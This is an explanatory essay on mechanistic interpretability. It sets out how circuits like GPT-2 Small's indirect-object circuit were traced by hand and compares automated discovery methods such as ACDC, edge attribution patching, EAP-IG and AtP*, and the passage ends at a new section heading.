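# Whether automated circuit discovery can replace manual effort in reverse-engineering frontier models

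## What reverse-engineering a language model by hand involves

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers design the training process but not the computations it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases, developers do not understand those computations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out and explain them in terms people can understand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

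Researchers first reverse-engineered language models by hand. A few of them would pick one narrow behaviour of one small model and trace it through the network, experiment by experiment. Software has since automated parts of this work. How much more it could automate, and whether that would be enough for the most capable models, depends on what the manual work involved.

### The parts of a transformer

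Almost every current language model is a transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The residual stream at that token's position starts as this vector. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers.

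Two sorts of layer write to it. An attention layer is a set of attention heads that run in parallel, and what a head does is move information from one token's position to another's. Leaving out some scaling, the output of a head at position i is

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_O W_V · x(j)

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The matrices W_O and W_V fix what the head takes from position j and how it writes it at position i. The attention shares come from a different pair of matrices, the query and key matrices. So where a head looks is separable from what it copies, and a researcher can study the two apart.

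An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) transforms the contents of each position without moving information between positions. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLP layers than with heads. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get the logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

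### Circuits and activation patching

Because layers only add to the stream, every later component has direct access to what an earlier one writes. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads or MLP layers, and whose edges are the paths from one node's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A finer graph could treat every neuron or token position as a separate node.

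To find out which nodes matter, researchers mostly rely on activation patching, which means replacing an internal value from one run of the model with the value from another run. The usual set-up needs two prompts. In the example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter then runs the model three times:

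1. On the clean prompt, storing the internal values.
2. On the corrupted prompt, to see how far the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. On the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's value overwritten by the stored clean one.

If the third run restores "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones carry such information.

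Experimenters can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the reverse denoising. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and the results can differ. If component C works only when both A and B give it the right input, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing because B still gives C the right input. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss parts of the circuit.

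The components that patching finds depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that handle the prompt's language and may miss those that recall the fact. Because patching always tests the difference between two prompts, a researcher has to choose which difference to study.

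Some experiments "knock out" a component by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average output over many prompts (mean ablation), rather than with values from another prompt.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

The standard example of hand analysis is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result maybe the third well-understood circuit in a real model, which gives an idea of how slowly researchers were finding such circuits.

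The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues picked the task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple procedure solves it: list the names, remove any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with 100 first names and 20 common places and objects, each one token long so that positions would line up.

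Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the same task at about 80%, presumably because it counts only the cases where the right name beats every other token in the vocabulary. The choice of metric, made before any patching starts, affects how often the model counts as failing.

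For the corrupted prompts they kept the sentence and put in three unrelated names, so that the grammar survives but no name is the right answer any more. Ordinary patching of a head changes everything downstream of it, which makes it hard to say whether the head acts on the output directly or through some other head. So they introduced path patching:

1. Run the model on the original and on the corrupted prompt and store all values.
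2. Run the original again with every head held at its original value, except the head under study, which gets its corrupted value. Record what the receiving component would now take in.
3. Run the original once more with only the receiving component's input set to the recorded value, and measure the fall in logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, written as layer and head, counted from zero) push towards the right answer. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. The researchers tested this by taking the residual stream at a name's position, passing it through the head's copying matrices, and checking whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in more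 than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, push against the right answer.

Next they asked why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's query vector determines where it attends, so they made the Name Movers' queries the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the Name Movers put more attention on the first "John". Using further prompts with names swapped or positions reversed, they separated two signals in the four heads' output: the identity of the repeated name and its position. With each signal coded as +1 when intact and −1 when inverted (and the name signal as 0 when random), the logit difference is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, so position has more than twice the effect of identity. The mean error of this fit is 7% of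 the baseline.

Tracing back one more step, they found the heads that detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Others attend to the token just after the first "John", relying on even earlier heads that record the previous token at each position.

At this point the researchers had a chain from input to output. To check whether they had missed any copies of the Name Movers, they knocked out all three, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, though they contributed little while the Name Movers were active. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit, bringing it to 26 of the model's 144.

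| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | signal that a name has occurred already, and where |
| Induction | 4 | the same job, by way of the token after the first occurrence |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
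| Negative Name Mover | 2 | push the copied name's logit down |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | mostly copy names to the output once the Name Movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness is how well the circuit does alone, with every other head replaced by its average. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Completeness is whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after losing the same heads. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search that built up the worst set one head at a time found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing. Minimality is whether each head makes a difference in some situation. Every head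 did, some by little more than 1%.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored at least as well on faithfulness alone, but the completeness test showed that it was missing components.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that one could have found such examples without the circuit.

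Much of the manual work in *Interpretability in the Wild* was judgement, as the paper openly acknowledges. It left the MLP layers out of the analysis. Knocking out any one of these layers did little harm, except for the first, but the model could no longer do the task with all the later ones removed, so the 26 heads are a circuit only with the MLPs running. The paper included backup heads with an effect above 2%, a cut-off it calls arbitrary. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like Name Movers, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The paper labelled three heads in its table "fuzzy" members of their class because their attention patterns were less clear, and it omitted some checks on the duplicate and induction heads for lack of time. A workshop abstract of the paper counts 28 heads instead of 26.

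Labelling the components also takes some judgement. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open research model, that an earlier study of the same task had classed as a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary text samples, the head gave the most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time. It is hard to say whether the label is wrong or holds only for some inputs, and a diagram that gives just the head's name doesn't show this uncertainty.

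### Four steps, and three meanings of "replace"

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, divides reverse engineering into four steps: decomposing the model into components, describing them, characterising how they interact to produce behaviour, and validating the descriptions.

The IOI study needed no separate method for decomposition, since the architecture already divides the model into heads. But Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single heads and neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a label that fits on one task may not fit on another. This is why Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with trained transcoders, whose units are meant to represent one concept each. For the other three steps, the IOI study used copy scores and attention patterns for description, path patching for interaction, and the three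 tests for validation.

Wang and colleagues moved back and forth between the steps in the list, using each description to decide where to patch next. They knew to search for heads acting on the Name Movers' queries because they had already worked out that Name Movers copy what they attend to. An automated search that locates the whole circuit before anyone has explained any of it follows a different process, even where it finds the same heads.

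In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues drew from several manual analyses, researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, then set the granularity of the graph, and only then start patching. They repeat the process with slightly different prompts or granularity until they are satisfied with the explanation.

So "replacing manual effort" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

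Automated circuit discovery can mean automating the search for a circuit. A person supplies the prompts, the metric and the graph, and a program returns a subgraph. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, does this by removing edges one at a time, and they left people to explain the parts. *MechRL* (2026) uses a trained agent for the search, but it does not automate interpreting what each component computes either.

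Automation can mean having a language model explain a circuit. Haklay and colleagues start where ACDC stops, with a list of components already known to belong to a circuit. They give a language model this list and 20 prompts, and have it run experiments on each component and write down its role. They see human expertise as the bottleneck in this step, since circuit analyses have typically taken substantial time and several researchers.

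Or it can mean automating the whole inquiry, including which behaviour to study and when to believe the answer. This is by far the largest of the three tasks. It includes choosing the corrupted prompts, suspecting that a working circuit might still have missed some copies, and deciding what to make of a circuit that keeps 87% of the behaviour in one test but differs from the model by the same amount in another. Wang and colleagues published their circuit and disclosed its gaps, which seems right, but they had to use their own judgment rather than rely on a score. The instruction to continue "until satisfied" can't yet be written as a stopping rule for a program.

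### What sets frontier models apart

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the label is temporary. Ameisen and colleagues called Claude 3.5 Haiku a frontier model in March 2025, but newer models have long since surpassed it. Four properties separate frontier models from GPT-2 Small, and they cause different kinds of problems.

The obvious obstacle to reverse-engineering larger models by hand is their size. Any component can feed any later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, while GPT-3 already had 96 in 2020. Of the six hand analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected, five concern GPT-2 or Pythia models, and the sixth describes a circuit of 64 heads in LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. A hand analysis of Chinchilla 70B, ten times that size, is an outlier. The number of components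 may not be the only difficulty. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next model up from GPT-2 Small, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads attended to neither of the two names.

Many large models also use mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer has many MLPs, called "experts", instead of one, and a small router sends each token to a few of them, so which components run depends on the input. A clean prompt and its corrupted version may go through different experts, and then a value from one run has no counterpart to replace in the other. To explain the model's behaviour, researchers also have to explain the routing.

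The IOI circuit explains how a model produces one token in one pass through the network. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes input for the next pass. A circuit for the final token could be correct but show little more than the model copying a conclusion from earlier text, while the work of reaching that conclusion is spread over thousands of earlier passes. Researchers would have to choose which of those passes to study, which is another judgement about what matters.

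The last obstacle, which better tools would not remove, is access. Patching requires reading and overwriting values inside the network. If a model's weights are closed, only the developer and those it gives access to can do this. Everyone else can only send text in and get text back, sometimes with a few token probabilities.

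## Finding the important connections by patching and by gradients

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit backwards from the output, interpreting each result as they went. A program can do the same tracing without the interpretation. ACDC does this by patching the edges of the model's computational graph one at a time. Later methods use gradients to estimate the effects of patching, or train a set of switches over the whole graph at once.

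### ACDC step by step

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) needs a computational graph of the model, a set of clean prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. For the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template and, like Wang and colleagues, corrupted them with three unrelated names. The algorithm then works like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
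2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and each node comes before the nodes that feed it.
3. Take the next node in this order and go through its incoming edges, starting with those from the latest layers.
4. Cut one edge. The receiving node now gets the sender's corrupted output in place of its current one, and all edges cut earlier stay cut.
5. Run the model on the clean prompts and measure how far its predictions are from those of the intact model. If this last cut made the distance grow by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
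6. Go on until no node is left.

The remaining edges are the circuit. The distance in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(t) is the intact model's probability for next token t, and Q(t) is the pruned model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

It is zero when the two models predict exactly the same thing and positive otherwise. Writing G for the intact model and H for the graph as pruned so far, ACDC removes an edge if

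KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ

The test compares each cut with the graph left by the previous cuts, so small losses can add up, and the rule doesn't cap their total. The result can also depend on the order of the cuts. In a small model that completes repeated sequences, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits when they visited the heads of each layer in increasing order.

The order in which ACDC tests connections matters most when two components do the same job. Suppose an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and x and y are the outputs of two heads, each 0 or 1. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. When both do, ACDC first cuts x and removes it because the result doesn't change. It then tries cutting y, but the result drops to 0, so it keeps y. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with this gate, and ACDC returned only one of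 the two inputs. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small and their backups are related in roughly this way, so the weakness extends beyond toy models.

The choice of metric also changes the result. One alternative to the KL divergence is the logit difference, which Wang and colleagues used, but pruning can raise it above the intact model's value. In one run of an early version of ACDC, it varied between 1.5 and 5.0. Heads that push against the right answer lower the logit difference, so a search that maximises it removes them. The KL divergence penalises departures from the intact model in either direction.

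### What ACDC recovered and what it missed

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits people had already worked out. On IOI, with τ = 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, and these nine were enough to do the task. So it made no false additions, but it left out 17 heads. The two Negative Name Movers were among the missing. (The paper's appendix contradicts itself on whether the nine include any Previous Token Heads.)

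Lowering the threshold to about 0.004 brought the negative heads back, in a circuit of 443 edges. That circuit also contained several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The search may have included these heads by mistake, or the hand analysis may have missed them, and the comparison can't show which. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the logit difference, no threshold recovered the negative heads.

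The best-known result is on the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 Small continues prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 are in the circuit that researchers found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. But the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of it.

Recovering a quarter may be less of a failure than it sounds, because the edge counts of the hand-made circuits depend partly on a convention. The original studies identified groups of components and which groups feed into which. Conmy and colleagues turned this into edges by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next, which gives 1,041 edges for IOI, some of which may never have mattered.

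To compare methods without fixing a threshold, they varied τ over a wide range. At each value, they measured the share of the reference circuit's edges that ACDC found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly kept. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. The table also shows Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the components. "Task metric" means the logit difference or a similar task-specific score.

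| Task and metric | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 |
| IOI, task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 |
| Greater-Than, task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 |
| Docstring, task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 |

ACDC found the 68-edge circuit using the task metric. Its score with that metric over all thresholds was 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. One well-chosen threshold still gave an excellent circuit, but someone studying a new behaviour has no reference circuit to help them choose the threshold.

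The patched-in values matter just as much. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. When they patched with zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. When they patched with values from corrupted prompts, the scores were 0.679 and 0.200. On GPT-2 Small, however, zeros usually gave worse results than corrupted values.

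ACDC matches a hand analysis most closely on the docstring task, in which a transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC returned 34 edges, compared with 37 in the reference circuit. It included head 1.0, which the original researchers had added only later to improve their circuit's performance, and showed for the first time how that head connects to the rest of the circuit. It left out three hand-picked heads, two of which play no part on these prompts.

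But the two circuits agree with each other much better than with the model. The intact model has a mean logit difference of 0.48 on this task. The reference circuit has −1.6 and ACDC's has −1.7, so each circuit, run on its own, favours a wrong name on average. A larger circuit of 98 edges, from an ACDC run that used the logit difference as its metric, scored 0.32. High agreement with a hand-made circuit is therefore not enough to show that a search has found what the model uses.

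### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. Conmy and colleagues compared it with a method that needs much less compute. This method uses gradients to score each node, and other researchers had designed it for pruning. On the IOI task, with the logit difference as the metric, it scored 0.836 and ACDC scored 0.589. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same idea to edges.

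A gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when an internal value changes slightly. To see how it can stand in for patching, take an edge from node u to node v. Let z be u's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. Because outputs simply add up in the residual stream, patching this one edge shifts v's input by z′ − z. Expanding the metric L as a Taylor series around the clean run gives

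L(patched) = L(clean) + (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v) + higher-order terms

Edge attribution patching (EAP) drops the higher-order terms. Its score for the edge is the middle term, which is the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input.

The method saves computation because three passes supply both factors for every edge. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives z′ for every node, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives z, and a backward pass, the same procedure that training uses, gives the gradient at every node's input. Scoring each edge then requires only one multiplication of two vectors. Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over many prompt pairs, sorted the edges and kept the top k.

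On IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC in two of the three tasks. In the third, ACDC with the KL divergence did better. EAP can't use that metric because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, where all its gradients are zero, so every edge would score zero.

Syed and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't explain why EAP outperforms the patching method it approximates. On the docstring task, its scores correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were on the whole about twice as large. EAP seems to work because it only has to rank the important edges near the top, which it can do even when it gets the sizes badly wrong. It also scores every edge from the same clean run, so the order of testing has no effect.

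Syed and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using EAP to discard some edges first and ACDC to prune those that remain. On the docstring task, this did better than EAP alone. The combination can't recover an edge that EAP has wrongly discarded, so its reliability depends on how often EAP gives an important edge a score near zero.

### Where a single gradient fails

A function of one variable is enough to show the problem. Let the metric be f(x) = tanh(x), which rises steeply near zero and flattens towards 1. The clean value is x = 3 and the corrupted value is x = 0.

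If the metric is tanh(x), and x is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching changes the metric by tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995. The gradient of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), which is only 0.00987 at x = 3, so the first-order estimate is (0 − 3) × 0.00987 = −0.030, about 34 times too small. This edge would rank far down the list even though cutting it destroys the behaviour. If the clean and corrupted values are swapped, the gradient at the starting point is 1 and the estimate is 3, about three times too large.

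The remedy is to take the gradient at several points between the two values and average. With five equal intervals and the midpoint of each:

| x | Gradient of tanh at x |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.915 |
| 0.9 | 0.487 |
| 1.5 | 0.181 |
| 2.1 | 0.058 |
| 2.7 | 0.018 |

The average is 0.332, and multiplying it by −3 gives −0.995, which matches the true change to three decimals. They match because the true change is the integral of the gradient over the path, and this product approximates that integral. The technique is called integrated gradients, and researchers had used it for years to find out which input words matter to a model.

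Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, brought it to edges under the name EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the clean and the corrupted prompt in m steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients at each node's input:

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v) on blend k

Blend k lies a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough, so the method takes about five times as much gradient computation as EAP. It can also use the KL divergence, because the gradients on a blended prompt are nonzero.

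EAP-IG is less exact than the tanh example suggests. Its points include the clean end of the path but not the corrupted end, and with five steps on tanh this gives about −0.70, which is still much closer to the true value than −0.030. More importantly, the method blends the prompts in a straight line, but the values at an edge deep in the network may not change in a straight line as a result. The average gradient is therefore not guaranteed to give the right change for that edge.

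Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Instead of checking the overlap with hand-made circuits, they measured faithfulness, with 1 for a circuit that does as well as the intact model and 0 for one that does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG always equalled or beat EAP:

- On Greater-Than the gap was small, around 0.1 for small circuits. On naming the country that a capital belongs to, it was at least 0.2 at every size.
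- On making a verb agree with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges. EAP had underrated the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, which this task can't do without. It had also picked many heads without any edge leading into them, and such heads carry nothing but corrupted information.
- On naming a category ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems"), EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, when EAP was only halfway there.
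- On IOI with the logit difference, both gradient methods got stuck near 0.6, while real patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP's circuits had looked good because they share most of their nodes with the circuits found by hand. But one missing edge near the input can stop a circuit from working while hardly changing that overlap.

EAP-IG does better than EAP because its estimates correlate more strongly with the true patching effects, at above 0.8 on all six tasks, and because it is better at choosing the very top edges, up to about the first 50. Beyond those, its ranking is no better than EAP's. This is not quite the explanation that the tanh example suggests, since EAP-IG's estimates of individual effects are not consistently closer than EAP's, and both methods make large errors. On the category task, EAP-IG's circuits did better than those built by actually patching single edges, so real patching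 is not an upper limit on performance. Hanna and colleagues are wary of that result, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the answer.

### Repairs for missed components

In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the causes of such misses one by one. They scored nodes rather than edges, treating each neuron, and each query, key and value vector of every head, as a separate node at each token position. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small.

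Researchers who use gradient scores care much more about false negatives than false positives. If a node's score is too high, a researcher can patch the node, see that little changes, and rule it out. Checking the highest-scoring nodes this way takes little compute. But nobody checks a node whose score is wrongly low, because it sits among millions of others.

One cause of false negatives is the tanh problem inside the attention mechanism. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a slight change to its query hardly moves the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole query may still send the attention somewhere else. The repair is to compute this first step exactly. The method takes the corrupted queries, combines them with the clean keys, works out the new attention weights, and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

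estimate = (patched attention − clean attention) · ∂L/∂(attention)

A similar calculation handles the keys. For all heads together, the repair costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a true total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 5%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect stops it from cancelling the direct effect.

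With both repairs, the method is called AtP\*. On a prompt about cities and countries in the largest model, Pythia-12B, the attention repair removed most of the false negatives among attention nodes, and the layer-by-layer repair raised the estimates for a few neurons that had been badly underrated. Kramár and colleagues measured success as the number of model runs needed to find and confirm the most important nodes. By that measure, the plain gradient method already beat all the alternatives they tried, including patching nodes in blocks, and AtP\* improved on it. AtP\* did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of text than on carefully matched prompts. Cancellation tends to be particular to one prompt pair, so the layer-by-layer repair's repeated backward passes help less when researchers average over many pairs.

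They also give a way to bound the effects of nodes that the ranking missed, which neither ACDC nor EAP offers. They set aside the top-ranked nodes and repeatedly patch random subsets of the rest. For each node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any missed node, at a confidence level such as 99%. The calculation assumes that the effects of separate nodes roughly add up, which fails when two heads back each other up.

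Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP\* ranks nodes, but not how well it estimates effect sizes, and they did not compare its output with any hand-made circuit. They expect gradients to work less well for large components such as whole layers, where patching makes a bigger and less linear change. Their version for edges is only a proposal.

### Learning a mask

Gradient methods score each edge as if it were the only one to change, but isolating a circuit requires cutting thousands of edges at once. A third family of methods optimises the whole selection together. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of clean and corrupted output it passes on. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective favours outputs close to the intact model's and penalises the number of components in use. At the end, the program rounds every number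 to 0 or 1.

Conmy and colleagues' version of Subnetwork Probing works this way. It scored slightly below ACDC with the KL divergence, and above ACDC with the task metric on IOI and Greater-Than. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, learns this kind of mask over the edges of the graph.

Another variant, IBCircuit, does not use corrupted prompts. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) gives IBCircuit's objective as a weighted sum of two terms, one for task performance and one that encourages a sparse mask. The ratio of the weights determines how small the circuit gets, so a person still has to choose that ratio, as with τ in ACDC and k in EAP.

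A search that optimises everything together can be flexible enough to assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by scrambling the weights of a small model so that it no longer had the behaviour, then running the search methods on it. A good method should fail on the scrambled model, and ACDC mostly did. Subnetwork Probing made some progress in imitating the original model with pieces of the scrambled one, especially when it patched with zeros.

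### Learning the search itself

Every method so far searches from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) tests whether a program can learn how to search. It trains a small neural network, called the policy, to prune the graph. At each step, the policy receives the current graph with a description of each edge. It can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. It gets a reward for each edge it removes and a heavy penalty if the circuit's faithfulness falls below a target. *MechRL* trained the policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 Small, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion.

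The frozen policy then pruned circuits for seven behaviours it had not been trained on, such as completing an acronym or a simple syllogism. On the two syllogism tasks, multiple choice and country capitals, the circuits had a faithfulness between 0.83 and 0.87. Brief further training on each new behaviour raised this to between 0.89 and 0.94. For the six behaviours with known components, the circuits contained most or all of them.

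The policy works only with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. It does more than copy the ranking, since 30 to 50% of the edges in its circuits would have been dropped by a cut-off at the same size, and deleting these edges made the circuit less faithful in nine of ten behaviours. But it can't recover edges that EAP-IG has already discarded. For induction, the completion of repeated sequences, a faithful circuit was possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges. That was too many for the policy, and the study left induction out.

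### How the methods compare

*MechRL* also compares old and new methods on the same graph and with the same measure of faithfulness. The table gives the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. The EAP-IG results use scores based on each task's own metric.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
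| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reached 0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not within 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country–capital | not reached (0.72) | not within 3,000 | 650 (reached 0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for eight of the ten behaviours (the paper's text counts nine). The sizes often differ by a factor of five or more, which matters a lot to anyone who has to explain the circuit. EAP-IG does well when a few edges carry the behaviour, but badly when many edges contribute. ACDC needed thousands of model runs per behaviour to find its small circuits. Once trained, the policy needs fewer, but the training is long, and *MechRL* itself says the method takes a lot of compute and underperforms.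 So far, the policy is interesting because it shows that a search procedure can transfer from one behaviour to another, but there is no practical reason to prefer it.

These results favour ACDC more than Syed and colleagues' did, at least partly because the metrics differ. Syed and colleagues counted edges shared with hand-made circuits, while *MechRL* scores circuits by KL divergence, which ACDC keeps low at every step. Hanna and colleagues also measured faithfulness, but mostly with each task's own metric. Seth and colleagues point out that the choice of values to patch in can even reverse the ranking of methods. A claim that one method is the best is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the metric and the type of patch.

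Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare discovery methods on the same fixed datasets. A researcher can't tell from its scores which method will work on a behaviour outside those datasets.

These searches are now easy to run. CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, offers thirteen of them through one interface, and it takes four lines of code to get from a model to a circuit with faithfulness scores. EAP-IG is the recommended default. Six of the thirteen methods have been tested on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families, while the other seven have so far been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

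### Edges without meanings

Patching and gradient methods both return a list of connections, sometimes with a score for each. The list shows which components feed into which others, but not what passes between them.

The gendered-pronoun circuit shows how much work remains at that point. Given "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", GPT-2 Small continues with "he". When Mathwin and colleagues ran ACDC on this behaviour in 2023, the node with the most incoming edges was the MLP of layer 7 at the word "is", which was unexpected because "is" has nothing to do with gender. ACDC helped by showing where to look, but the researchers had to work out the explanation themselves. In their explanation, early components process the name, heads 4.3 and 6.0 move the information from the name to "is", and heads 9.7 and 10.9 retrieve it from there to produce the pronoun. To support this, they checked where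 the heads attend in ordinary runs of the model and did more path patching by hand.

The list can also leave out a distinction that the explanation needs. Researchers who analyzed the docstring model by hand had found that head 1.4 does two different jobs at two token positions. ACDC's output shows the head as a single node, because Conmy and colleagues ran the search on a graph that didn't separate positions. Separating them would have made the search much slower.

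## Building attribution graphs from transcoders

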